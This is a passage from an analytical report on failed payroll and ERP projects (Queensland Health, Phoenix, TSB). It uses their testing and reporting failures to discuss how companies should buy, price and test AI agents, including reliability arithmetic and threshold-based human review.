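The payroll part of the contract began at A$6.2 million and ended at A$25.7 million, after about 220 contract changes. Many added requirements that the original definition had missed. In mid-2009 the state spent A$9 million trying to finalize the requirements, but failed.

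The wider programme was also in trouble. By October 2008 the state had paid IBM about A$32 million, but IBM had met none of the contract's performance criteria. IBM now forecast that the whole programme would cost A$181 million, slightly more than Accenture's losing bid. The state abandoned everything except the health payroll.

IBM said this was because departments had asked for more in the year since the tender. It also argued that a software developer depends on the customer's rules to know what correct pay is. Chesterman accepted some of this. He described Queensland Health as passive, "perhaps lazy", in explaining its requirements, and acknowledged that IBM had urged the state to stop changing them. But he held that IBM should have done more than wait for instructions, because it had presented itself as experienced with such systems and was managing the whole project.

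In his statement to parliament as Queensland's premier, *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report*, Newman (2013) contrasted a price of A$6.194 million with an eventual cost of about A$1.2 billion. The comparison can mislead because the smaller figure was IBM's original price for building an interim system, while the larger one was for running it. IBM's own price rose about fourfold, which is still a serious increase.

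### Optimism and deliberate understatement

Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to expect a project to go better than similar projects have gone. Flyvbjerg uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for cases in which planners or bidders knowingly present a figure more attractive than the realistic one to win approval. An optimistic bidder needs better information, such as the final costs of comparable projects, but a bidder who understates costs on purpose already has that information and will probably stop only if penalized for it.

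Flyvbjerg and two colleagues had earlier studied 258 transport projects and found that almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and that forecasts had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest forecasters would have learned from their mistakes. The evidence is suggestive, but selection could produce much the same pattern. If governments tend to choose the projects that look cheapest, the chosen estimates will be too low in every decade, even if forecasters are honest and competent.

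Evidence of whether a particular bidder set its price too low on purpose or out of optimism has to come mostly from inside the firm. An internal estimate written before the bid and far above it, or a plan to recover the difference through later changes, would point strongly to deliberate understatement. Working papers that derived the low price step by step would suggest honest optimism. A buyer can also learn from asking the bidder to bear part of any overrun, since a firm that believes its own estimate should expect to pay less under that term than one that doesn't.

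IBM gave the inquiry several explanations for its lower price. One of its executives said it had reviewed more than 1,300 tender documents and removed duplicated effort. She listed savings of A$53.3 million: A$25 million in travel, A$14.5 million in profit, A$10 million from using different staff and A$3.8 million from lower charging rates. These savings cover most of the drop from the bottom of IBM's August range, but leave about A$40 million of the drop from the top unexplained. The state would also still pay for travel, because IBM would now bill those costs separately. Another IBM witness gave two different accounts of his own.

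Chesterman suspected that IBM had based its price on the money the state had left rather than the cost of the work, but he said he could not make a definite finding. The later forecast of A$181 million doesn't prove his suspicion, because an honest underestimate would also have risen. Whatever IBM's motive, the large, unexplained fall in price gave the state reason to investigate whether the work could be done for A$98 million, but nobody did.

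### Why Queensland gave up its claims

The contract did protect the state by barring IBM from billing for final acceptance until the system had completed three successful pay runs with no serious defects outstanding. IBM missed the deadline of 30 April 2010, and the state's solicitors advised that it was probably in material breach. The state could withhold payment and claim damages up to the contract's value, initially A$88 million. IBM denied any breach and blamed most of the problems on the state's data and payroll processing.

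The state settled with IBM in September 2010. IBM agreed to repair 35 of about 94 significant defects by the end of October and to do some further work for a fee. In return, the state paid the money it had withheld and released IBM from all claims over the system, although nobody had estimated what those claims were worth.

Officials had feared that the payroll would collapse if IBM left. Chesterman concluded that they were wrong, and that the state's own technical staff could have told them so. He did not criticise the preference for negotiating, and he declined to say whether the settlement was imprudent. Anna Bligh, the premier in 2010, defended it as a judgement about the public interest, which involved much more than the state's legal rights. The settlement shows how far the state's bargaining position had weakened since 2007, when it could choose between bidders. By 2010 it believed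 that it could not pay its hospital staff without IBM.

### Zimmer Biomet's suit against Deloitte

A dispute between two private companies raises similar issues, though so far there are only allegations. Zimmer Biomet, an American medical device maker, sued the consulting firm Deloitte in September 2025 for US$172 million over a new SAP system. According to Loeb & Loeb (2025), the law firm representing Zimmer Biomet, the complaint alleges that Deloitte won the work by falsely claiming it could deliver on time and within budget, with minimal customisation. *Zimmer Biomet sues Deloitte for $172M*, in Becker's Spine Review, reports that the company also accuses Deloitte of concealing defects before the system went live in July 2024.

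Deloitte asked the court to dismiss the suit that November, arguing that Zimmer Biomet had not properly notified it of the breach, according to *Deloitte asks court to throw out $172M Zimmer lawsuit* in Becker's Spine Review. If that argument succeeds, the case could end without a ruling on whether the assurances were false.

Whoever wins the dispute, the way Zimmer Biomet bought the system shows how an integrator's incentives can differ from its customer's. Belden, writing for the consultancy UpperEdge, reports that Deloitte spent ten months analysing the company's operations and produced a business case forecasting a net benefit of US$197 million to US$316 million over ten years. Deloitte then received a US$69 million order to do the work. A firm that stands to win the contract has an interest in finding large savings, so there is good reason to have someone else check its forecast, even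 though the firm may well know more than its customer about what a system can save. UpperEdge's *Deloitte’s Defense Unfolds* adds that the contract tied milestone payments to the planned launches. Such payments reward an integrator for going live, even if the system does not yet work well.

### What vendors sell as an agent

"Agent washing" means selling ordinary automation, or a chatbot, as an AI agent. Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors claiming to sell agents actually sold them. The estimate is rough, Gartner sells advice on choosing vendors, and a looser definition of an agent would raise the number. Relabelled software can still be useful, and a fixed program might handle simple refunds more reliably than an agent would. But a shop is harmed if it pays extra or cuts staff because it expects the software to handle unusual complaints, and the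 software can't.

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) compared how AI agents are marketed with how people use them. They first reviewed 102 consumer products marketed as agents, whose makers promised that the products would operate other software, create things such as slides and websites, or do research and give advice. They deliberately included products that might not meet a technical definition of an agent, so their sample cannot show how common agent washing is.

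They then recruited 31 people who had never used an agent and gave each of them two of three tasks, using OpenAI's Operator or a rival, Manus: planning a holiday, making slides, or deciding how to spend US$2,000 on personal development. Participants mostly succeeded, but the researchers had chosen tasks they knew were simple and feasible. Even so, 14 of the 31 met at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message when this happened, and some people assumed they had done something wrong.

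The participants' ratings show why one demonstration is a poor basis for buying. On a usability scale from 0 to 100, Operator scored 89 for the holiday task and 70 for the slides, while Manus scored 78 and 91. A buyer who saw only one task would have preferred whichever agent scored higher on it. Each score came from just 10 to 13 people, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Participants also rated both agents generously even when a task failed, perhaps because agents were new to them, so an audience's approval is weak evidence that a product works.

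Agents have improved greatly since that study, so its error count is a poor guide to current products, but vendors still choose what to demonstrate. An agent that fails on 30 per cent of real complaints has about a one in three chance of handling three in a row correctly (0.7³ = 0.34), and a vendor can improve those odds by rehearsing.

The agents organisations used in 2025 were often more limited than the marketing might suggest. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners, 86 of whom had a system in production or a pilot. They found that 68 per cent of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Three-quarters of the teams relied on expert feedback or on comparing versions with real users instead of formal benchmarks. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks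 and focused on deployed systems, so these teams are probably among the more capable.

It seems, then, that a vendor may have no measured success rate to give a buyer who asks for one. Pan and colleagues also found that a newer model can break an agent built around an older one, and that some teams kept old models running for this reason. A contract should therefore specify which version of the model the buyer tested and what happens when the vendor replaces it.

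### Agents that arrive without a purchase

When a vendor adds an agent to software that a company already uses, the agent doesn't go through a tender, so the company may never compare it with an alternative. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025 over a similar change to household subscriptions. Microsoft had added its Copilot assistant to Microsoft 365 and raised the price. The regulator alleged that Microsoft misled about 2.7 million customers by not telling them they could keep a cheaper plan without Copilot. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. Copilot in this case was more an assistant than an agent, but a business can also end up paying for a feature it never decided to buy.

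Managers may also be in a hurry to have an agent of some kind. Most of the CIOs in Dataiku's earlier survey thought their roles would be at risk if AI didn't produce measurable gains within two years. These CIOs have some of the same motives as the Queensland officials whose programme had stalled, although the survey doesn't show that anyone bought too early as a result. Competitors' announcements probably add to the pressure without adding much information, because companies have more reason to publicise a launch than a withdrawal.

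### Regulators and false claims about AI

US regulators and prosecutors have acted against some false claims about AI made to investors and small businesses. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission settled charges against Presto Automation, which sold an AI system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-taking, but most orders still needed human help. That April, prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that promised to complete online purchases automatically. They alleged that he had raised more than US$40 million while contractors overseas completed the purchases by hand. In August the Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which sold AI for sales calls, alleging that its false promises about earnings and refunds had cost some small businesses as much as US$250,000.

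All three cases involve specific statements that an investigator can check, such as those about whether a person was completing the orders. A promise that an agent will "transform" customer service gives a regulator much less to test. It would also be hard to enforce in a contract, so a buyer needs to replace it with a measurable commitment before signing.

### Paying by the action or by the result

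Some vendors charge for each action an agent takes, so they earn more if the agent is less efficient than promised. The customer pays the difference, much as Queensland paid for requirements that the original contract had missed. Suppose a refund takes five actions in the vendor's demonstration, at 10p each. Real customers send blurred photographs and forget their order numbers, so the agent needs 12 actions on average. The shop then pays £12,000 for 10,000 refunds instead of £5,000.

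Charging by the result could correct this. If the shop pays £1 for each refund request that the agent settles and nothing for those it passes to a clerk, a vendor that exaggerates the agent's abilities will lose revenue. The shop will also discover the exaggeration quickly, because it sees thousands of results a month, whereas Queensland waited more than two years for its first pay run.

Much depends on how the contract defines a result. Intercom introduced a price of 99 US cents per resolution for Fin, its customer-service agent. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Some of the customers who left had presumably given up. The shop could use a stricter definition and pay only if the customer does not complain again within 30 days, and have a clerk check a random sample of the agent's decisions. Even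 then, a wrong refund of £60 would cost the shop £60 and the vendor only its £1 fee. The vendor would have little reason to prevent such losses unless the contract made it share them.

Pricing by result is also less useful when the quality of the work takes months to judge, or when the vendor can blame a failure on the customer's data, as IBM did. It works only if the customer can refuse payment. Queensland sensibly defined a result as three successful pay runs, but it waived its claims because it thought it could not manage without IBM. A shop that has dismissed its refund clerks may likewise have to accept whatever the vendor offers, because withholding the fee and switching the agent off would leave it with too few people to process refunds.

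## Testing that is cut short before launch

A buyer who can't judge a vendor's promises can still test the product before depending on it. But testing comes late in a project, when spare time and money have usually run out. The managers of Canada's Phoenix pay system skipped some tests and never repeated others that the system had failed. Queensland Health tested its payroll system for a year, then lowered the pass mark until the system could pass. The evidence on AI agents is thinner, but most of the teams researchers interviewed in 2025 had no standard set of test cases.

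### What each test can catch

Suppose a new payroll system must pay nurses double on public holidays. A function test checks that rule alone, for example by confirming that eight hours worked on Christmas Day produce sixteen hours' pay. A test of the whole system checks whether those hours arrive correctly from the rostering software, whether the tax is right, and whether a pay run for every employee finishes overnight.

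In user acceptance testing, a payroll clerk might try a shift that starts on Christmas Eve and ends on Christmas morning. Clerks handle such shifts every year, but the programmer may never have considered them. Parallel running can also expose errors in combinations that nobody thought to try. A pilot adds everyday problems, such as managers who approve rosters late.

The contingency plan also needs testing. It may depend on the finance office issuing several thousand emergency payments by hand in two days, and a rehearsal is the easiest way to find out whether the office can do that.

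These tests overlap, and a team that does thorough parallel running could reasonably write fewer acceptance tests, but the order matters. Brett Cowan, the consultant who managed the last phase of Queensland Health's acceptance testing, told Chesterman that acceptance testing should give users confidence in a system that already works. If users are still finding hundreds of basic faults at that point, the earlier tests probably missed faults they should have caught.

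### Why delays come out of the testing time

A project might allow eight months for building and four for testing. If building takes eleven months and the launch date stays the same, only one month remains for testing, so a 38 per cent delay in building removes 75 per cent of the testing time. The software probably needs more testing than planned, because whatever made it late is likely to have caused faults as well.

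Testing also takes several rounds. Testers report faults, developers repair them, and the testers test again. If each round takes three weeks, four months allows five rounds. One month allows only one, so the team will find faults but have no time to check the repairs.

Cutting tests is also easier than dropping a function or delaying the launch. A manager who drops a function has to tell the department that asked for it, and one who delays the launch has to explain the new date to a board or a minister. An untested function can look like a tested one on a progress chart. In July 2009 Tony Price, who directed the payroll project for Queensland Health, wrote that repeated schedule changes had compressed the testing and reduced its quality. He was blaming IBM, so he wasn't neutral, but the testing records support his claim about quality.

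### Phoenix went live with missing and failed functions

Phoenix's testing problems began with its budget. In spring 2012 IBM told the Canadian government that the system would cost C$274 million to build and install. The Treasury Board, which controls federal spending, had approved C$155 million in 2009. According to the Auditor General of Canada, the department in charge never considered asking for more. Instead, the three executives running the project worked with IBM to make it fit the budget.

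The executives removed or deferred more than 100 important functions and decided not to test some of the others. They also assigned fewer people to the work and cut the gap between the two launch dates from seven months to two. The deferred functions included retroactive pay and the automatic calculation of some of the extra pay owed to employees standing in for a superior. The executives planned to add these functions once all 101 departments had moved to the system. They did not recalculate the expected savings, although some depended on automating this kind of work.

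The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions needed by pay advisers at launch, and 30 of them were missing. Of the remaining 81, about 16 (20 per cent) had failed the department's own tests, and nobody had retested them. Developers may have repaired some of these, but the department could not know without a retest. About 41 per cent of the functions in the sample were missing or had failed their last test. If the sample was typical, the same was true of about 400 of the 984.

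The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole, and its pay advisers never completed their final tests. The planned pilot would have tried Phoenix in one department while the old system continued to process the actual pay. In June 2015 the executives cancelled it because critical functions had major defects, the system was unstable, and rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. The defects and instability justified postponing the launch even more than the pilot. The department didn't assess what it would lose by launching without a pilot.

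The first 34 departments could have served as a late, expensive pilot for the other 67. The auditors later calculated that 30 per cent of employees had errors in their pay of 6 April 2016, two weeks before the second group joined. The auditors gave no comparable figure for the old system, so it is unclear how many of these errors were new. Still, the original gap of seven months would have given the department time to investigate them before it moved the other departments.

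The department's contingency plan was also unusable. The department finished it less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it. The plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped working, not if it kept running and paid people incorrectly, as happened. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would stay in operation while staff dealt with the problem, but the plan did not specify who would do this or how.

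It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the lack of testing. The Auditor General of Canada linked the missing functions, especially retroactive pay, to the growth in pay errors and unprocessed requests, which is good evidence that the scope cuts did harm. But the department launched despite known weaknesses, so further bad test results might not have stopped it.

### Queensland changed the pass mark

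Queensland missed its first deadline in 2008 and then postponed its launch several times. The project aimed for November 2008, May 2009, August 2009 and November 2009, and went live in March 2010. Acceptance testing took far longer than planned, and the number of faults did not fall.

| Phase of acceptance testing | Planned end | Actual end | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | Mid-February 2009 | 9 April 2009 | 412 |
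| Third | 26 June 2009 | 17 August 2009 | 1,003 |
| Fourth | 5 October 2009 | January 2010 | 1,007 |

If a system is nearly ready, each phase of testing should usually turn up fewer defects than the last. Testers found about 1,000 defects in each of two successive phases, which suggests that many more remained, though the comparison is rough because the phases differed in length and content. In the fourth phase, they classed 14 defects as "showstoppers" and 805 as major, a category that included wrong pay results.

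The test plan was strict at first. The system could not enter or leave acceptance testing until IBM had resolved every showstopper and every major defect. Chesterman traced how the parties weakened this rule:

- In May 2009 the third phase began with numerous major defects unresolved. The project board also agreed to disregard the existing severity ratings and ask only whether a problem had to be solved before launch.
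- In July, officials and IBM agreed to reclassify a number of major defects as minor, which would let testing move to its next stage on time.
- In September the fourth phase began with 11 major defects outstanding.
- On 24 December a contract change allowed the system to leave testing with major defects, provided that there was a plan to manage them. The same change deemed the system to have passed.

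Cowan's final report, in January 2010, listed 26 known defects in the two most serious grades.

IBM objected that raw defect counts were misleading because some reports were duplicates or mistakes, and others described things that Queensland Health had never asked for. This objection has some merit, particularly because the two sides had never agreed on a full list of requirements to test against. But IBM's own testing manager thought that only about 24 per cent of the major defects were duplicates, mistakes or impossible to reproduce, which was close to Cowan's estimate. Receiving the wrong pay also harms an employee just as much when the cause is a missing requirement as when it is a programming error.

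David Manfield, an expert witness at the inquiry, said lowering a defect's rating was generally acceptable if the team documented the reason and the project board considered it. For example, a clerk might be able to correct a rare error by hand in two minutes. But the scale of the changes worried him. A hundred such corrections, each reasonable alone, could be more than the payroll office can manage in a fortnight, and nobody had assessed that combined risk.

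The parties relaxed a speed test in a similar way. In late 2008 IBM had to show that the system could complete its Sunday processing in 8 hours and its Monday processing in 6. By December the Sunday run took 8 hours 34 minutes and the Monday run more than 10 hours. Officials decided that IBM had passed "half" of the test and let the project continue, although the contract allowed them to hold IBM in default.

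IBM finished testing the whole system in early 2009, then changed the software for months as testers found defects and the state altered its requirements. It retested only the parts it had changed and those it expected the changes to affect, which Cowan found "astounding". This method works only if developers can predict every effect of a change, which is difficult when overtime, leave and tax all depend on each other. Chesterman concluded that IBM had probably not properly tested the version that went live.

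Running the new system in parallel with the old one could have exposed many of the remaining errors. With about 78,000 staff, a single fortnight would have produced about 78,000 results to compare. The project team had decided at the outset against a full comparison, perhaps because clerks would have had to enter every change twice, and did not reconsider when the defects mounted.

### The danger of keeping the old system

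The best defence of Queensland's launch is that waiting was dangerous too. The supplier no longer supported the old payroll system, LATTICE, and managers feared it would collapse and leave everyone unpaid. Delay would also have cost an estimated A$1 million a month. Janette Jones, one of the officials involved, thought LATTICE could possibly have lasted another six months, but that fixing the new system would have taken about two years.

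Chesterman rejected this defence. He found that even if the risk of a collapse was high, the board had not calmly compared it with the risk of launching, or looked hard enough for ways to keep LATTICE running. The state's technology agency was itself supporting LATTICE, and Philip Hood, who led that work, said the support would have continued if the launch had been delayed. The two risks also differed in certainty, because nobody knew whether LATTICE would fail, while Cowan had warned that the new system would certainly have many faults, though he couldn't say how many or how serious.

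An organisation whose old system is in poor condition has an extra reason to start testing early and to pay to keep that system running. Otherwise, it may have to launch the new system whatever the tests show.

### TSB tested one data centre out of two

Private companies also leave gaps in their testing. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about five million customers, moved from its former owner's computer systems to a new platform. Customer records transferred correctly, but many people then could not use their accounts online, by telephone or in a branch. The platform was meant to run from two data centres at once, but the performance tests before the launch had covered only one, according to a 2019 review by the law firm Slaughter and May for TSB's board. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022.

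TSB ran tests, but on a different setup from the one its customers would use. A company could easily make the same mistake with an agent, for example by testing it on a cleaned-up copy of the order database and then connecting it to the real one.

### How companies checked their agents in 2025

The best evidence on how companies test agents comes from Pan and colleagues. Of the 60 answers they received on how many steps an agent takes before a person intervenes, 68 per cent gave ten or fewer and 47 per cent gave fewer than five.

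Of the 31 people who answered another question, about how their teams evaluated agents, 74 per cent said that humans checked the results. With so few answers, the true share among similar teams could be from about 57 to 86 per cent. The study describes these teams as relying primarily on human evaluation, which is a slight overstatement, since respondents could choose several methods and 52 per cent used a language model as a judge.

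The 20 teams interviewed had 14 agents in production and 6 in pilots. Fifteen teams had no benchmark (a set of tasks with known correct answers). The other five built their own, mostly from old logs, test cases and support tickets.

This isn't necessarily careless. Two teams needed months to collect and label examples, because fields such as medicine have little public data. One agent helped clinicians get insurers' approval, and its team might learn of a mistake only when an approval was late or a claim lost money. Many teams also limited the harm an agent could do. Some agents could read a company's systems but not change them, and others worked only for employees, who could spot errors more easily than customers.

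The study therefore doesn't show that these agents went live too early. Checking every result by hand is a sound precaution for as long as somebody does it. The danger comes later, when a shop whose clerks have had to approve every refund decides that they can stop. The clerks' reviews give the shop a good set of test results only if it recorded each proposal they rejected.

Only 39 per cent of surveyed teams with deployed agents had compared them with the software or people that previously did the work. The nearest equivalent in an ERP project is parallel running. Doing this with an agent can take little extra work, because a shop can send the agent copies of real complaints without asking clerks to enter anything twice. The low figure suggests that many teams missed an easy test, although another 26 per cent said they had no meaningful baseline to compare with.

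These results cover April to November 2025. The models that teams named in the interviews, such as OpenAI's o3, are now well out of date, and newer agents can work alone for much longer. The ten-step figure has therefore probably changed the most. How hard it is to get reliable answers to test against depends less on the model, so that may have changed more slowly.

### Why long tasks need very reliable steps

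Suppose an agent has a 99 per cent chance of completing each step correctly, and one wrong step spoils the task. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times:

- 10 steps: 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent
- 50 steps: 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent

To complete 99 per cent of its 50-step tasks, the agent could get only about one step in 5,000 wrong. This helps explain why teams in 2025 brought in a person after a few steps.

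The 61 per cent is probably too pessimistic for a good agent, which may notice that a payment has failed and try again. Errors also tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so for the same average error rate per step, more of the other tasks are free of errors. A team should therefore measure success on complete tasks instead of multiplying rates for single steps.

### How many successful trials are enough

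The limit of roughly 3/*n* after *n* faultless trials comes from a short calculation. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the company needs about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim.

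Checking 3,000 refund decisions is a lot of work, but it is feasible. If each check takes five minutes, one clerk would need 250 hours, or nearly seven weeks.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Testers who ran 3,000 versions of the same complaint about a cracked kettle would learn almost nothing about how the agent handles a customer with two accounts and a partial refund. Even a fair sample contains few rare cases. If such a customer appears once in 2,000 complaints, a sample of 3,000 has about a 22 per cent chance of including none. Queensland Health had as many as 24,000 pay combinations, so a random sample would have missed many of them. Testers need to add rare and costly cases deliberately and report those results separately.

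### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

Many companies can use an agent whose work people check, so they need to know whether the agent and its checkers together make few enough mistakes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The researchers work mainly at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services for AI and so has an interest in companies testing more.

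In the version they tried, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. If its confidence is above a threshold, the company accepts the answer, and otherwise a person reviews the case. The reliability of the combined system is:

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

Here *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and *h* is the reviewers' accuracy on the rest. A company chooses the reliability it needs, then looks for the threshold that achieves it with the least review.

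The researchers tested 16 AI systems on 750 medical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used half of the cases to choose each system's threshold, then tested the same threshold on the other half. A system passed if the lower end of its 95 per cent confidence range reached the 76 per cent target.

In the first half, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 per cent, so an ordinary ranking would have placed them level. Both passed in the second half, but GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6 per cent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better indicator of its errors than GPT-5.4's was. Sonnet 5's accepted answers were right about 84 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.4.

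Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that comparing systems at a single target can mislead. Some systems output only a few confidence levels, so a company can't set the threshold exactly where it wants. Qwen-3.7-Plus had a better confidence signal than MiniMax-M3 and the same accuracy, yet needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold was stricter than necessary. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 could also differ at another target.

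A more serious weakness is that nobody reviewed the cases. The researchers assumed that human reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time, but reviewers would receive the cases the agent was least confident about, which may be hard for people too. GPT-5.4 would still have passed with reviewers who were about 81 per cent accurate, and Sonnet 5 with reviewers who were 68 per cent accurate. A company using the method should measure its own reviewers' accuracy, for instance by having a second person recheck a sample of their decisions.

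The 76 per cent target would also be far too low for paying wages. Under the 90 per cent assumption, none of these systems could have exceeded 90 per cent at any threshold, because even their most confident answers were less accurate than the reviewers. The study is useful for demonstrating a method, but it doesn't show that any of the 16 systems was ready for a hospital.

The method's most useful rule for a company under pressure is that nobody may change the threshold after seeing the final results. GLM-5.2 appeared to reach 76.2 per cent with very little review, but it failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5 per cent. Its developers would then have to choose a new threshold and test it on new cases. Queensland instead rewrote its conditions for leaving acceptance testing and declared that the system had met them.

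The approach is harder to apply when a reviewer steps in halfway through a task. If a clerk corrects an agent's second message to a customer, the customer's reply may change, along with everything after it. A company therefore can't estimate the correction's effect from old records and has to run or simulate the whole conversation with the clerk involved. Parallel running has the same limit, because it can compare an agent's first decision with a clerk's but can't show how the customer would have replied to the agent.

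### Why a new model needs new tests

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and accessible data that the company tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the same instructions can produce different behaviour, which is why some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept older models running. A model that is better on average can still be worse at one company's work, perhaps because it interprets an ambiguous refund rule differently.

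Queensland's partial retesting was risky because IBM might have misjudged which parts of the payroll system a change would affect. A company that moves its agent to a new model has no list of changed parts to start from, so it can't assume that an update meant to improve the agent's writing left its handling of damaged goods unchanged.

Changing the model may also stop the review process from working. Suppose a shop accepts any refund decision its agent makes with at least 90 per cent confidence, because the old model was nearly always right at that level. A new model might report 100 per cent confidence in most cases, as some Gemini models did in the medical audit test. Most decisions would then go through without review, including many of the wrong ones, even though the shop had not changed its threshold.

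Chatrath and colleagues recommend rerunning the agent and repeating the qualification after any material change to the model, tools, environment or type of case. If only the cost of review or the required reliability changes, the company can recalculate from the old results. The company therefore has to pay for testing repeatedly. A shop that needs seven weeks of a clerk's time to check 3,000 decisions, and whose vendor changes the model every three months, would spend more than half of that clerk's year on testing. It could reduce the work by staying on one version for longer, if the vendor allows it, or by keeping a person in charge of the decisions where mistakes would be most expensive.

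## How bad news fails to reach the people who decide

Test results can prevent a premature launch only if they reach someone who has the authority to stop it and who acts on them. In a large project, a warning may have to pass from a payroll clerk to a team leader, a project manager and a committee before it reaches the official in charge. Researchers call people's reluctance to report bad news the mum effect, and decision-makers' failure to act on the bad news they receive the deaf effect. Both contributed to the launch of Canada's Phoenix pay system. Whether they also affect AI agent deployments is so far mostly inference.

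### Why people keep quiet

A tester who reports a fault serious enough to make a launch unsafe may immediately annoy her manager, delay her colleagues' work and get a reputation for being difficult. If she says nothing, the developers may repair the fault in time, and if they don't, others will probably share the blame.

Some managers don't report problems because they sincerely expect to solve them. One auditor of government IT projects, quoted in *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014), thought that managers rarely lied, but put off reporting a problem until the next month because they believed they could overcome it. A manager who does this every month can reach the launch date with the problem still unreported, without ever deciding to hide it.

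Mark Keil of Georgia State University and various colleagues have studied people's reluctance to report troubled projects for decades. *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) describes an experiment that varied how much harm would follow from staying silent and how badly people on the project had behaved. Their model explained a significant part of the variation in reluctance. Later experiments found that willingness to report also depended on the organisation's climate, time pressure and the opportunity to shift blame. But participants in such experiments respond to imaginary projects and have no job to lose, so they may be more willing to report bad news than they would be at work.

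Surveys of people on real projects avoid that problem, although they rely on people admitting to misreporting. The surveys that Keil and colleagues summarise found more misreporting among people with high career ambitions, and less in organisations that followed rules strictly. Anandasivam and Premm surveyed 91 professionals who had worked on systems for government agencies, and found that they were more likely to bias reports on projects that were large, were important or had too few controls. If that holds generally, reports are least reliable on the projects where a bad launch would do the most damage.

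### How a troubled project comes to look healthy

Many organisations summarise a project's status as green, yellow or red. *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (Snow, Keil and Wallace, 2007) examined how managers shade such reports. A simulation in this line of work, based on the opinions of a few risk experts and 56 project managers, suggested that managers bias 60 per cent of their reports on high-risk projects and are twice as likely to make them too optimistic as too pessimistic. That implies that 40 per cent of reports are too optimistic and 20 per cent too pessimistic. Nobody compared the reports with the true state of the projects.

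Suppose a company has 100 projects, 30 of them in serious trouble, and that bias occurs at these rates and always changes a project's colour. Of the 30 troubled projects, 12 will appear green, and of the 70 sound ones, 14 will appear red. Executives will see 68 green projects, of which 18 per cent are in trouble, and 32 red ones, of which 44 per cent are fine. Real bias is often too mild to change the colour, so these percentages are probably too high, but they show how a modest bias makes both colours less informative.

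Keil and colleagues studied how managers produce such reports in a US state where an independent oversight board could cut off funding for any major IT project. Over ten months they interviewed 95 people, some more than once, mostly about nine projects. They found misreporting on eight of the nine. When the study began, the board had rated eight of the projects green and one yellow.

Few of the reports were plainly false. Managers used subtler methods:

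- One supervisor's reports included training figures that showed the deadline was impossible to meet, but he did not mark this as a risk, and the board didn't notice.
- Another project delivered every numbered release on time by quietly leaving functions out.
- A third reported itself complete with about US$150,000 of work unfinished. Its managers had moved this work into later phases that were too small for the board to oversee.
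- A fourth reported contractors' pay at the budgeted US$60 an hour, whatever the contractors actually charged.

Two of the state's own reviewers rated their confidence in the monthly reports from all 33 projects that submitted one. Their most common rating was 70 per cent, and they did not fully trust any of the reports. The study shows that a project can satisfy its reporting rules while its managers know that it will miss its deadline. It covers one state and a non-random sample, so it can't show how common misreporting is elsewhere.

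### Why executives discount warnings

In the example above, nearly half of the red reports were false alarms, so an executive's doubt about one may be reasonable. But the deaf effect covers more than reasonable doubt. *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear* (Sarens and Nuijten, 2016) adopts an earlier definition, in which a decision-maker does not hear, ignores or overrules a report of bad news and continues a failing course of action.

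Whether people heed a warning depends partly on who gives it. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) describes a laboratory experiment in which people were more likely to disregard bad news from someone who lacked credibility or whose job did not include reporting it. The second condition is a serious problem for software projects, because the first person to see a fault is often a payroll clerk, whose job does not include reporting software faults.

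*Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two further experiments. Participants who saw the messenger as a partner found the warning more relevant, thought the risk was higher, and were less willing to continue the project than participants who saw the messenger as an opponent. The effect was weaker when the researchers described the choices in terms of losses, which is how managers of a late, expensive project are likely to see them.

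Escalation of commitment makes a warning harder to accept. A manager who has spent heavily on a project may continue it rather than admit that the money is lost (the sunk cost effect). Sarens and Nuijten also describe a completion effect, in which people who believe they are nearly finished care more about finishing than about whether the result is worth the cost.

*Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects* (Keil, 2019) describes a database replacement at California's motor vehicle department that was initially estimated to cost US$29 million. The head of the department's data centre told the director, Frank Zolin, that the project was "a turkey". Zolin continued because the department had already committed US$35 million or US$40 million. He later said that he had probably wasted another US$6 million to US$12 million trying to save that investment.

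He should have compared the cost of finishing with the value of the finished system. If another US$12 million would produce a system worth US$20 million, continuing is sensible. If the system would be worth US$5 million, the department should stop. The amount already spent is the same in both cases and should not affect the choice.

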